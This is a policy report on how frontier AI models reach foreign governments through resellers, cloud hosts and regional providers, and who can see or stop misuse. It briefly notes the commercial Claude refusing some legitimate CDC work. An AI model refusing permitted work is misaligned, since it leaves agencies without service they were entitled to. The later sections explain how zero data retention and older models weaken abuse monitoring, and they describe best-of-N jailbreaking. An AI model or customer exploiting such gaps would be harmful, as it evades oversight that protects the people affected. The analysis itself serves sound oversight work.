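# Responsibility for Safety When Frontier AI Models Are Resold to Foreign Governments

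## Who stands between a model's developer and a foreign government?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, train these models and sell access to them, and governments are now regular customers. A government outside the developer's home country often buys access from a cloud company, a local reseller, or a regional firm that runs the model in its own data centres, rather than from the developer. If a government agency then misuses the model, or relies on it where it fails, several companies in two or more countries have contributed to the result. The companies that had a duty to prevent that result are often not the ones that had the means to do so.

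Nobody has a full list of these chains. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues come closest in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026). They used software to collect more than 13,000 public documents, dated from November 2022 to October 2026, and mapped a network of about 9,700 organisations from them. They call a company "upstream" of another if it supplies something the other needs for its AI work, and they call the recipient "downstream". As they acknowledge, public documents omit private deals. A contract between a regional provider and an interior ministry is the sort of deal that stays private. Outsiders can therefore describe mostly the chains that companies advertise, plus a few that end up in court.

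### The parties and the basic terms

The developer trains the model and owns the rights to it. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Developers of the strongest models mostly share the weights with only a few trusted hosts. They sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's servers and receive the answers.

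Any company between the developer and the final customer is an intermediary. A cloud host is an intermediary that owns the servers. A reseller sells access to a model running on the developer's or a cloud company's machines. A regional provider hosts, adapts or operates the model for customers in its part of the world, some of them in third countries, meaning countries that are home to neither the developer nor the provider. Then comes the deploying government: the ministry, agency or force that puts the model to use. Past it are the people whose visa, benefit claim or police file the model touches, who signed nothing. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call these people recipients. (Their vocabulary needs some care. They use "deployer" for a company in the middle that adapts the model, while the EU's AI Act uses the same word for the organisation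 that uses it.)

Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, describes three in the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's model. Training makes the model more likely to follow human values and intentions. Separate software monitors for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Customers also agree by contract to a usage policy, the developer's list of forbidden and restricted uses. Two other practices support the policy. A know-your-customer (KYC) check, a term from banking, establishes who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the product for. Abuse monitoring is the review of model traffic, by software and by people, for breaches of the policy.

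### Five arrangements, from most to least developer control

A developer gives up the least control when the intermediary handles only the sale. In Thailand, for example, eCloudvalley, an authorised Anthropic reseller, offers subscriptions to Claude's business version, along with training, in its marketplace listing *ECV*. This arrangement is also ordinary in the US, where the government's purchasing agency, GSA, sends federal agencies that want Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini to a reseller. Such a firm may know the buyer well, but it has no part in running the model.

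On a cloud marketplace, the cloud company runs the models on its own machines, but it isn't always the seller. Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud company AWS, offers models from many developers. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic itself sells the Claude models there, while AWS sells the Qwen models, which Alibaba developed. A ministry using Bedrock may therefore contract with either the developer or the cloud company, depending on the model it chooses. Anthropic's terms for Bedrock let it ask who the customer is and what the customer does with the model, and suspend access for breaches. A distributor may also be involved. Softprom (2026), for example, announced that it would sell Claude through Bedrock in Eastern Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia, with local commercial and technical support. Its announcement was about enterprise customers,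 but a ministry that bought the same way would receive one invoice for a service involving a distributor, a cloud company and a developer.

A government is further from the developer when it uses an application that an intermediary has built on the API. Cassava Technologies, a pan-African technology company, has launched an exchange that gives mobile operators access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others through one platform, which Cassava manages. bne IntelliNews' *Cassava launches Africa's first telecom AI exchange linking OpenAI, Google and Anthropic* (2025) reports that the exchange was still in its pilot phase and that Cassava was hosting it in regional data centres to comply with local data-protection law. The models themselves may run elsewhere. If a ministry bought a chatbot from a mobile operator that used the exchange, both the operator and Cassava would stand between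 the ministry and the developer.

Some buyers want the model itself inside their region. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* sets out plans for a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with 200 megawatts due in 2026. The project's partners include G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. OpenAI listed government among the sectors that would use its tools, and said the site could serve up to half the world's population within a 2,000-mile radius, which includes many third countries. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) reports a series of further agreements, signed after the emirate's crown prince met OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI did not say in the original announcement which partner may read the traffic or cut off a customer. In a related deal, the regional provider is a party to the contract. The Abu Dhabi Department of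 Government Enablement (2025) signed a multi-year agreement with both Microsoft and Core42, G42's cloud company, for the emirate's government cloud.

A developer has the least control when the weights run on the partner's own servers, or on servers with no outside connection. Google offers its Gemini models this way. Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, describes a "connected" version, in which Google manages the software on the customer's hardware, and an "air-gapped" version, which is fully disconnected. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* names three Singapore government agencies among the early adopters, and an official from one of them says on Google's own page that he or she looks forward to building AI agents for national security work. Under Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, Google can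 permit partners to resell the product and may suspend a customer that fails to keep the models secure. But if the servers are disconnected, Google presumably needs the customer's cooperation, or its own staff on site, to enforce a suspension.

A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download loses even the right to suspend an account, because there is no account. Core42 (2025) put OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on its own cloud within days of their release, for public-sector and commercial customers worldwide, and it can serve them without OpenAI ever learning who they are.

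The best evidence on what a developer can do after handing over a closed model comes from the Pentagon case. The customer there was the developer's own government, but the technical position should be much the same abroad. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic's role was limited to providing the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor. Anthropic could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. The court described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". Cloud companies and the Pentagon tested each new model before use, without Anthropic's supervision.

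Anthropic had a motive to play down its control, since the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk partly on the theory that it could sabotage a deployed model. It had already told an appeals court, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported, that it had no "kill switch". The government, however, produced no evidence to the contrary in the California case and backed away from the claim. (The wider dispute went on. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) covers a later ruling in the government's favour.)

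The table gives the usual position in each arrangement, but contracts vary. The row on regional hosting is the least certain because companies tend to announce those deals without disclosing the terms that determine who has control.

| Arrangement | Holds the contract with the customer | Runs the servers | Can read the traffic | Can change the safeguards | Can switch the service off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
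| Reseller handles billing | Reseller for the purchase; developer for the usage policy | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer; reseller can end the subscription |
| Cloud marketplace | Developer or cloud company, depending on the model | Cloud company | Cloud company; developer sees what the cloud company passes on | Developer (model); cloud company (added filters) | Cloud company; developer through its contract |
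| Application built on the API | Intermediary | Developer or cloud company (model); intermediary (application) | Intermediary; also whoever runs the model, often without knowing the final customer | Developer (model); intermediary (its own filters and instructions) | Intermediary for one customer; developer for the intermediary's whole account |
| Model hosted in the buyer's region | Regional provider, developer or both | Regional provider or cloud company | Host; developer if the contract and the technical set-up allow it | Developer (model); host (added filters) | Host; developer if it keeps a technical means |
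| Weights on the partner's own or disconnected servers | Partner or developer; for open weights, whoever offers the service | Partner or government | Whoever runs the servers | Whoever runs the servers (filters); with open weights, also the model itself | Whoever runs the servers; developer has at most a right on paper |

### An invented example

In this invented case, a US developer licenses its model to a regional provider in another country. The provider uses a single account with the developer to serve 200 government agencies in several third countries. They include a tax office that uses the model to draft letters, a hospital authority, and a police unit that uses it to summarise informants' reports and rank the people named in them for follow-up. It matters a good deal whether the model runs on the developer's servers or the provider's.

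No public source documents a chain of exactly this kind, but parts of one exist. G42 has been looking for government work outside its home country. *UAE's G42 signs pacts to explore AI infrastructure in Greece* (Nagraj, 2026) reports initial agreements that extend to government services, and *G42 in Greece* (Yovchev, 2026) describes them as memoranda of understanding, which may not become contracts. G42 also markets what it calls digital embassies. MENA Tech's *Group 42 unveils digital embassies, Greenshield for portable AI sovereignty* explains that a government's data and systems run on infrastructure abroad but stay under that government's own law, with Core42 operating the technical controls. A UAE official told TRENDS MENA that the aim was to serve every government, whatever its size or location. If the scheme grows as intended, one company will operate AI systems for many states.

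### Why knowledge is split

Suppose the developer in the invented example has found in testing that its model mixes up people whose names look alike when transliterated into Latin letters. The provider knows that one of its customers is a police unit, and in which country. The police know that officers detain whoever is at the top of the list. Anyone who knew all of this would see the danger at once, but no party does, and what each one knows gives it little cause for alarm.

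Reed and colleagues describe the same split in general terms. Developers understand their models' limits and known failures but not how customers will use them. The companies in the middle, which are often smaller and less technically capable, adapt the model for the settings where harm occurs. Users understand their own use best but may not know about faults that someone further up the chain has already found. Reed and colleagues attribute this partly to commercial confidentiality, which keeps knowledge of risks inside each company. A company may also not realise that it has created a risk. Some risks arise only when several companies' work is combined, so they first appear when the user switches the system on.

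The Pentagon case includes a small, real example. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Once Anthropic became aware of this, it worked with outside partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The fix required both the developer's knowledge of the model and the agency's knowledge of its own work. Someone also had to notice the problem, and the agency had every reason to complain about the refusals. An agency that is misusing a model has no such reason, so the developer can't rely on it to report the misuse.

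The split gets worse over time, in ways that depend on how the model is hosted. Where the developer or a cloud company runs the model, an update can introduce new errors into a downstream product without the deploying organisation's knowledge. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) identifies this as one source of a "nobody's fault" environment. Where the model runs on disconnected servers, a fault the developer has since fixed remains until someone installs the replacement. Google Cloud gives customers of its air-gapped product 30 days to install each new release, unless Google operates the system for them.

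Governments may also prefer that the developer know less. In the contract talks with the Pentagon, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, based the company's proposed limits on its understanding of the model's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and said it did not want to second-guess military operations. The Pentagon's memorandum justifying the risk label still gave as one of its grounds that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active operations. This apparently referred to a remark one executive made to a software vendor, and Amodei had confirmed beforehand that the company did not object to the use. A foreign ministry would have at least as much reason to resent questions from an American company, and a regional provider that wants to keep the ministry's business has little incentive to pass them on.

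How responsibility should be divided is contested. Reed and colleagues argue that putting the whole burden on one party makes it answerable for things outside its knowledge and control. They would take account of what each party contributed, knew and could have prevented, while keeping the user primarily responsible. They have regulated businesses such as banks in mind, and their research received funding from Microsoft, a large cloud host. A bank has a regulator that can demand answers, but a foreign police force may have none that the developer or the provider could turn to, which makes it harder to leave the main responsibility with the user. Ignorance in these chains is also partly a choice. Customers pay extra for servers that no outsider can see into, and developers choose to sell on those terms, so a developer that says it could not have known has to explain why it accepted the arrangement.

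## What do developers' contracts require of a reseller?

When a model runs on someone else's servers, the contract may be the developer's only leverage over the buyer. Developers publish their standard terms, and Carahsoft, which resells software to US public agencies, has posted the versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms that those agencies sign. Comparing the agency versions with the standard terms suggests which duties a government customer will accept.

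### Anthropic's standard terms

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to organisations that buy Claude for business use. These customers do not need approval to build Claude into products for the people and organisations they serve. But under clause D.4, they may resell the service only as Anthropic has expressly approved, and they may not help anyone else resell it without approval.

The terms do not define reselling. Giving a ministry a login and an empty prompt box presumably counts, while offering it a tool for drafting tax letters presumably does not. Many products fall between these, and the provider initially has to judge whether its own product counts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI would start screening outside services that give users direct access to its models on 20 November 2026.

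Clause D.2 requires customers and their Users to follow the usage policy and the list of supported countries. The customer must also cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify its identity and its use of the service. This is the closest the terms come to a know-your-customer (KYC) check, and it works only if Anthropic asks. The clause does not mention the identity of the customer's own customers. A request for the names of government users seems reasonable, but a reseller that had promised its ministries confidentiality might contest it.

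Under D.5, the customer is responsible for everything that happens under its account. It must promptly tell Anthropic if it believes someone has compromised the account or is attacking it, for example by flooding it with traffic. It has no duty to tell Anthropic that one of its own Users, properly logged in, is breaking the usage policy. Anthropic has no right to audit the customer's records.

The suspension clause, I.3, is much stronger. Anthropic may cut off all or part of a customer's access if it reasonably believes that the customer or any User is breaking the rules. It need only make reasonable efforts to give notice, and it owes nothing for the resulting losses. Ending the contract for a breach takes longer, because the customer has 30 days to fix the breach. But Anthropic can also end the contract for no reason on 30 days' notice.

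Clauses K.2 and L.3 govern financial liability between Anthropic and a provider. Suppose a provider pays Anthropic $2 million a year, and one of its Users breaks the usage policy. If the breach costs Anthropic money directly, Anthropic can recover at most the last 12 months' fees, or $2 million, and can't claim for lost profits or goodwill. If a person harmed by the breach sues Anthropic and wins $10 million, the provider must defend the case and pay the whole judgment under K.2, because the cap does not apply to indemnities (promises to cover someone else's legal losses). The exception is a claim that arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, lawbreaking or breach of the agreement. Anthropic's indemnity to the provider covers only intellectual property claims, so it would not cover a provider sued because the model confused two people.

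Clause M.8 bars the customer, here the reseller, from giving access to people or countries, or for uses, that US or other applicable law prohibits. The reseller therefore has to work out what export law requires for each of its own customers.

### What changes when a US agency is the customer

An agency that buys Claude through Carahsoft has two contracts. It places an order with Carahsoft, which sets the price, and it agrees directly with Anthropic to an adapted version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. These contracts mention the reseller agreement between Carahsoft and Anthropic only in passing. Anthropic may end the agency's service if Carahsoft fails to pay, and need not keep serving the agency once the reseller agreement ends.

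The government version keeps the duties to answer questions about identity and use and to report a compromised account. The indemnity does not apply to federal agencies covered by the Anti-Deficiency Act, a law that stops them from committing money Congress hasn't granted. Anthropic may still suspend or terminate for a breach, but only as federal law on contract disputes permits. While a dispute is pending, it must keep performing, and it must comply with the decisions of the government's contracting officer. If an agency insisted that its use was proper, Anthropic might have to go on supplying the model while the two sides argued.

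A new usage policy generally doesn't apply to these agencies until their next order or additional purchase, unless the law requires the change. If an agency considers a change material, the parties negotiate. The copy that Carahsoft posted includes a usage policy from June 2024, which Anthropic has since rewritten. Two customers of the same developer can therefore have different lists of forbidden uses.

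OpenAI's agreement for US agencies, in a version GSA approved on 30 April 2026, is similar. The customer may not resell or lease access to its account, or sell API keys (the codes that identify an account to the developer's servers). It must not let its end users break OpenAI's policies. A government addendum replaces the customer's indemnity with promises, including one not to use the service in breach of the agreement.

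OpenAI may suspend service when the law requires it or in a "security emergency", which is defined broadly enough to include any use that could reasonably result in a credible risk of harm. If a single user is the cause, however, OpenAI first asks the customer to suspend that user, and it must tailor any wider suspension to the problem. The addendum makes any suspension for a violation subject to the federal disputes process, during which OpenAI has to keep performing the contract. It is unclear how these provisions would work together in a real emergency.

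The two developers also differ on what they may tell others. Under Anthropic's terms, prompts and answers are the customer's confidential information, which Anthropic may generally share outside its own staff, agents and advisers only where the law requires it. OpenAI has more freedom to share information, because once it has suspended or terminated a customer, it may disclose information about abusive content where this is reasonably necessary to protect a third party from harm. That could allow it to warn a victim or another provider, though it has no duty to do so.

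An addendum for the version of OpenAI's service that meets FedRAMP (the US government's security standard for cloud services) contains a reporting duty that Anthropic's standard terms lack. An agency that builds on OpenAI's API in this environment must run moderation software. If it detects notable spikes in high-severity abuse, it must notify OpenAI and discuss them in good faith. A rise in volume triggers this duty, so a single grave misuse might not. An agency that committed the abuse would also have to report itself. The duty applies only in a US government environment.

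Most of these changes come from American law. A foreign ministry could ask for similar ones, and many probably would, since Anthropic's standard terms require private arbitration of disputes, in English, in San Francisco or Dublin. Which changes a ministry gets depends on its bargaining power.

### When the sale goes through a cloud company

Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer that uses Claude on Amazon Bedrock, where Anthropic is the seller, pays Amazon and must follow both Amazon's policies and Anthropic's. Anthropic accepts no responsibility for the cloud platform and has no technical access to the customer's instance or the content there. The same terms cover Claude on Vertex AI, Google's equivalent of Bedrock.

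Because Anthropic is the seller of its models on Bedrock, it can enforce its terms against a ministry without persuading AWS to act. If AWS is the seller, as with the Qwen models, the developer presumably has to rely on whatever AWS has promised it. Anthropic's advantage as the seller is limited, because it may depend on AWS for any sign that it should investigate.

### The agreement for partners, and the contracts that stay private

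Anthropic also has a programme for companies that promote Claude and help customers use it. The *Claude Partner Network Agreement* expressly gives members no right to resell or sublicense the service, so a regional provider would need another contract that permits it to do so.

The agreement's clause on government projects applies when a partner accepts funding or other benefits from Anthropic for work with an existing or potential government customer. If the benefit is money, the government must gain from it through free or discounted products. The partner must obey procurement law, avoid conflicts of interest and tell the government in writing that Anthropic is supporting the project. The aim is to stop a consultant from advising a ministry to buy Claude without disclosing that it takes Anthropic's money. The clause does not cover how the ministry uses the model.

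The definition of "Governmental Entity" includes any enterprise or fund in which a state body, or a member of a royal or ruling family, holds at least 30%. Sales to a partly state-owned telephone company could therefore count as government work. The definition may also cover the partner itself, particularly in countries where the state invests in technology companies. Such a partner may still join if it has disclosed the state's stake in writing.

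Anthropic can inspect a partner's books and records during the agreement and for a year afterwards to check compliance with the agreement and the law. It can also ask about the partner's customers where they relate to the programme. The partner must immediately report any government investigation or formal allegation against itself or its staff, and must report a confirmed security incident involving Anthropic's confidential information within 72 hours. The partner must also cover third-party claims arising from its participation or its projects, except to the extent that Anthropic directly caused them. Other liability is capped at $50,000, with exceptions such as fraud. These controls mostly concern bribery, sanctions and the partner's own honesty. Anthropic can terminate the agreement immediately if a partner's breach of the usage policy creates a material risk, but the partner has no duty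 to look for breaches by its customers.

The most important contract here is between the developer and an authorised reseller, but negotiated contracts of this kind are mostly secret. In December 2026, Anthropic's public index of legal documents listed terms for businesses, consumers and schools but no reseller agreement. The partner agreement refers to further terms in a guide on a partner portal, and any separately negotiated contract governing a partner's participation overrides it. It also treats the existence of negotiations as confidential. A reseller contract could require audits, checks on each ministry and reporting of misuse, or none of these.

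The table compares the public versions.

| Term | Anthropic, standard | Anthropic, US agencies through Carahsoft | OpenAI, US agencies through Carahsoft | Claude Partner Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to resell | Only with express approval | Only with express approval | No resale of account access or API keys | None from membership |
| Flow-down | Users must comply; no set wording for the customer's own contracts | As in the standard terms | Customer must not permit end users to break OpenAI's policies | Partner answers for its staff, agents and participating affiliates |
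| KYC | Customer answers reasonable requests about its identity and use | As in the standard terms | Customer meets any KYC duties under export law that apply to its end users | Anti-bribery checks; disclosure of state ownership |
| Developer's right to audit | None | None | None | Books and records |
| Notice to the developer | Compromised or attacked account | Compromised or attacked account | Unauthorised access; for the API under FedRAMP, spikes in severe abuse | Compromised or attacked account; investigations of the partner; security incidents |
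| Suspension | On reasonable belief of a breach by the customer or any User | For a breach, subject to federal dispute rules; temporarily for a risk to the service | Legal requirement or "security emergency", subject to federal dispute rules | From the programme, for listed risks and breaches |
| Indemnity from the buyer or partner | Claims over inputs and policy breaches, without a cap | None from agencies under the Anti-Deficiency Act | Deleted | Claims from participation or projects, without a cap |
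| Export | No access where US or other applicable law forbids it | As in the standard terms | Compliance with trade law; no use in embargoed countries or outside supported ones | Compliance with US, EU, UK and other applicable rules |

For Google's disconnected servers, too, the agreement with a reselling partner is a separate document.

### Usage policies and the exceptions for governments

Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* covers everyone who submits inputs to Claude. It expressly includes customers who come through cloud companies and authorised resellers, and the end users of products built on the model. Some of these people have not accepted any terms, so Anthropic's practical remedies against them are to cut off access or to pursue the customer that signed.

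Several of the prohibitions concern work that governments do. Users may not have Claude make or suggest decisions to investigate, arrest, charge or sentence someone. They may not use it to track people without consent, for predictive policing, or to pick out material for a government to censor. Other official uses are permitted with conditions. If Claude recommends whether someone should receive a benefit, asylum or a place on a hospital waiting list, a qualified person must review the recommendation, and the person affected must know that AI played a part. (Reviewers may skip some decisions that are wholly in the person's favour.)

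Anthropic rewrote parts of its usage policy after seeing governments misuse Claude. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which took effect on 12 November, refers to state media outlets and government propaganda offices that used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The company said most of its changes clarified existing rules. The policy already banned such campaigns, but the ban was spread over several sections.

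Under the policy, Anthropic may make exceptions for "certain governmental customers" by agreeing limits that suit their public mission and legal powers. It must first judge that the contract and the safeguards deal adequately with the possible harm. The policy gives resellers and cloud companies no power to make exceptions, and it does not require Anthropic to consult anyone or announce the result. Its wording does not limit exceptions to the United States.

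Little is publicly known about the exceptions. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* (2024) described a set of them for "carefully selected government agencies". They allowed legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, for example to combat human trafficking or to identify covert influence and sabotage campaigns. The description lists types of work but not which agencies qualified. A person whose data such an agency analyses cannot find out which version of the policy applies.

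There is evidence that Anthropic refuses governments. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, drawing on reporting by Semafor, describes US law enforcement agencies that felt stifled by the policy. The Pentagon's supply chain label followed another refusal, in which Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, as ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) notes. In these cases the customer was powerful and the dispute became public. It is harder to know whether Anthropic would hold as firmly, or at all, in a private negotiation with a foreign ministry and a reseller eager for the sale.

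### Where a buyer is, and who owns it

Developers also limit access to a list of supported countries, but a company in an unsupported country can get around this by setting up a subsidiary elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic addressed this by extending its restrictions to companies majority-owned from unsupported regions, wherever they operate.

The rules that took effect on 12 November 2026 again cover both location and ownership. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that they exclude people and businesses in unsupported areas, which include China, as well as overseas companies controlled from those areas. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) reports the same exclusion for organisations under Russian control, including those that use Claude through cloud platforms. Kommersant called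 the new rules a tightening in its headline, though much of their content restates the rule from the year before.

Enforcement seems uneven so far, though the evidence is anecdotal and concerns individuals. EconoTimes reported that some users said they lost their accounts after verifying their identity with a Chinese passport, while others said they could still use Claude. Ownership is harder to check than a passport because it can run through several holding companies, and in a resale chain the developer may never learn the name of the final company. The usage policy therefore also forbids customers to give others access in breach of the regional rules. A provider that serves several third countries has to check each country against the list and look into the ownership of any corporate customers.

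If Anthropic removes a country from the list, US agencies that buy through Carahsoft generally have six months to stop using Claude there. The standard terms give customers no such period, and changes to those terms normally take effect after 30 days.

None of these requirements depends on how a government behaves. Because the test is whether a customer's country is on the list, a police force with a long record of abuse can pass and a harmless charity can fail.

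### The terms applied to the invented provider

In the invented example, the provider serves 200 government agencies through a single account. If the developer uses terms like Anthropic's standard ones, the provider is the customer and the agencies are its Users. The provider needs the developer's approval to sell them plain access to the model, but it may not need approval to sell them finished applications. The developer may then have no occasion to ask who the final customers are.

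The usage policy covers all the agencies, but its requirements depend on how each one uses the model. The tax office can send reminders drafted by the model without special steps. If the model drafted a letter advising a taxpayer on deductions, a qualified person would have to review it, and the letter would have to disclose the use of AI. The same two conditions apply if the hospital authority uses the model to help set waiting-list priorities. The police unit breaches the policy if it has the model rank people for follow-up, because the ranking suggests whom to investigate. Only the developer, not the provider, could grant an exception.

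But the agencies have no contract with the developer, and the standard terms don't require the provider to copy the policy into its own contracts. A careful provider would do so anyway, because it bears the consequences of a breach. A separate rule for Claude's workplace plans does require customers to tell their users that the policy applies.

The remaining duties apply only to the provider, which must answer the developer's questions, protect the account, obey export law and pay if someone sues the developer over the police unit's rankings. The police have these duties only if the provider imposes them. The developer's main remedy is to suspend all or part of the provider's access, which the terms allow. If it can't separate the police unit's traffic from that of the provider's other customers, it must either leave the police connected or cut off the hospital authority too.

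If each agency accepted the developer's terms directly, as US agencies do when they buy through Carahsoft, the developer could question the police unit itself and suspend only that unit. But the developer would probably have to accept less favorable terms, because a government that signs directly is likely to ask for the protections that US agencies have, including removal of the indemnity and a right to continued service during a dispute.

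Suppose an employee of the provider notices what the police are doing. The standard terms do not require the provider to tell the developer. The provider must answer truthfully if the developer asks, but the developer has no particular reason to ask. The usage policy invites users to report outputs that may be inaccurate, biased or harmful, but reporting is optional and the invitation does not cover a customer's conduct. The provider would, however, have to report a compromised account promptly, for example if someone stole the police unit's password.

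Membership of a scheme like the Claude Partner Network would add little to the provider's duties. The provider would have to notify the developer if prosecutors opened an investigation into the provider itself, or if someone made a formal allegation against it. A newspaper report about the police would not by itself trigger that duty. The public contracts also offer little to a person whom the police wrongly detain. OpenAI's agreement for US agencies and Anthropic's partner agreement both give outsiders no rights, so that person would have to rely on the law of a country where one of the parties can be sued.

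## Who can see misuse when a model is sold through an intermediary?

A developer may have the right to question a customer or cut it off, but it needs a reason to do so. The most direct place to find one is the traffic, meaning the requests a customer sends and the answers it gets. Suppose the police unit in the invented example gives the model 40 reports from informants and asks which of the people named in them the police should visit first. Whether anyone outside the unit could notice this depends on who runs the servers, which model the provider bought and which privacy options it chose.

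The company running the model can monitor requests for misuse in several ways. A classifier, a smaller program trained to recognise harmful content, can score each request as it arrives. If the company stores the traffic for a while, software can compare requests, and employees can then read what the software flags. These two steps catch misuse that a classifier misses, but they expose more of a government's business to outsiders.

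### On the developer's own servers

If the provider buys directly from OpenAI, OpenAI by default records the traffic in abuse-monitoring logs and keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. Customers can apply for two exemptions. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps the text of prompts and answers out of the logs. Zero data retention (ZDR) does the same and also stops some features from saving conversations for the customer's later use. A customer with either exemption becomes responsible for making sure that its users follow OpenAI's policies. In the invented chain, the provider would have to make sure that the police, its own paying customer, follow them.

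OpenAI still runs automated checks on each request from these customers. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can withdraw an exemption for particular models, and its staff may then read what the checks flag. But it notifies the customer in writing beforehand, which gives a customer who is misusing the model time to stop or go elsewhere.

According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company doesn't keep prompts or answers by default, except for features that need storage and for its most capable models. If its automated systems flag a conversation, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years, even for a customer with zero data retention (ZDR).

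Zero data retention (ZDR) makes some misuse much harder to find, because a classifier has to judge each request on its own before the company discards it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking as an example of an attack that this can miss. In such an attack, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. Misuse by a government can also be apparent only across many requests. One request to summarise an informant's report looks like ordinary police work, but three hundred in a week, all about members of one opposition party, look like political surveillance. Software can detect that pattern only if someone has kept the earlier requests.

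This is Anthropic's stated reason for treating its strongest models differently. Since June 2026 it has designated some of them as "Covered Models". Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Claude Fable, which is on general sale, and Claude Mythos, which only approved partners can use. Anyone who uses these models must agree to have their prompts and answers stored for at least 30 days, whichever cloud they use. Under Anthropic's service terms, this requirement overrides any earlier promise of zero data retention (ZDR). On Anthropic's own servers, employees can't read the stored conversations by default. When software flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and the system records each access in a log that they can't alter.

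There are two ways around the rule. A provider that wants less monitoring can choose an older Claude model, which keeps its old settings. Anthropic also offers some customers temporary zero data retention (ZDR) on the Fable models for their own internal business applications. A company that resells access wouldn't obviously qualify, although Anthropic lets eligible business customers use the option through certain products built on Claude.

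### Through a cloud company

Anthropic has never seen much of what customers do with Claude on Amazon Bedrock. Under the Bedrock terms (Anthropic, 2024), AWS sent Anthropic usage data, such as the volume of a customer's requests and notices that someone had submitted harmful content, but not the content itself. The matching terms for Google's Vertex AI (Anthropic, 2024) listed only the volume of requests as an example of usage data.

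When Fable 5 launched, Bedrock had a setting that let AWS keep a customer's data and share it with Anthropic, the model's developer. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reported that AWS advised customers to use Fable 5 only in separate projects with that setting and to leave other work under zero retention. AWS has since retired the arrangement. According to AWS's *Data retention*, a customer that wants to use a Fable model must now let AWS keep its traffic for up to 30 days and review it. The content stays inside AWS, and Anthropic does not receive it.

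How closely AWS monitors use depends on the model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores all traffic for the Fable models, runs software over it and may have its own staff read whatever a classifier flags. It stores only flagged traffic for OpenAI's closed models, and none for older Claude models such as Opus 4.8. If AWS suspects a breach, it may email the account holder with questions and may suspend a customer that doesn't reply. In the invented chain the account holder is the provider, so the email would go to the provider and not to the police.

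These rules still allow AWS to send Anthropic an alert without the content, as it did in 2024, but nobody at Anthropic could check the alert against the requests. Anthropic's service terms let it carry out safety reviews of Covered Model traffic on cloud platforms too, so it currently has a contractual right to review more than it can technically access.

On Foundry, Microsoft's Azure service, two developers' models get nearly opposite treatment. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself, and OpenAI can't see the prompts or answers. When Microsoft's software finds signs of abuse, it may select a sample of the customer's traffic for review by AI and then, if necessary, by people. Human reviewers get access through secured workstations after a manager approves the request. For deployments in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there. A customer can apply for "modified abuse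 monitoring", which ends the storage of traffic and human review, though software may still scan traffic as it passes. If it detects severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review again.

Claude on Azure is different because Anthropic operates the model and processes the data, according to its announcement *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists two hosting options for customers, "Hosted on Azure" and "Hosted on Anthropic". InfoQ (2026) reported that even with the first option, automated safeguards can flag content for Anthropic's trust and safety staff, and the content then leaves Azure. A ministry that switched from an OpenAI model to Claude within Azure would therefore change which company might read its flagged requests.

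Google and AWS each sell Claude in two forms, which differ in who handles the data. The cloud company handles it on Bedrock and on the Google-managed service that Anthropic's contract calls Vertex AI, where stored traffic from Covered Models stays with Google. Anthropic handles it on Claude Platform on AWS and on Google's "Anthropic managed" version, under the same rules as on its own API. An official who knows only that the ministry buys "Claude through Amazon" therefore can't tell whether Anthropic's staff could ever read its requests.

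### In-country processing and disconnected servers

Governments that want their data kept in the country often ask for data residency. OpenAI promises to store data locally in ten regions, but it promises to process requests locally only in the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates, and may process requests from the other regions elsewhere. tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* reported that the UAE option was open to public bodies as well as businesses, and that tasks such as authentication and analytics could still run outside the country.

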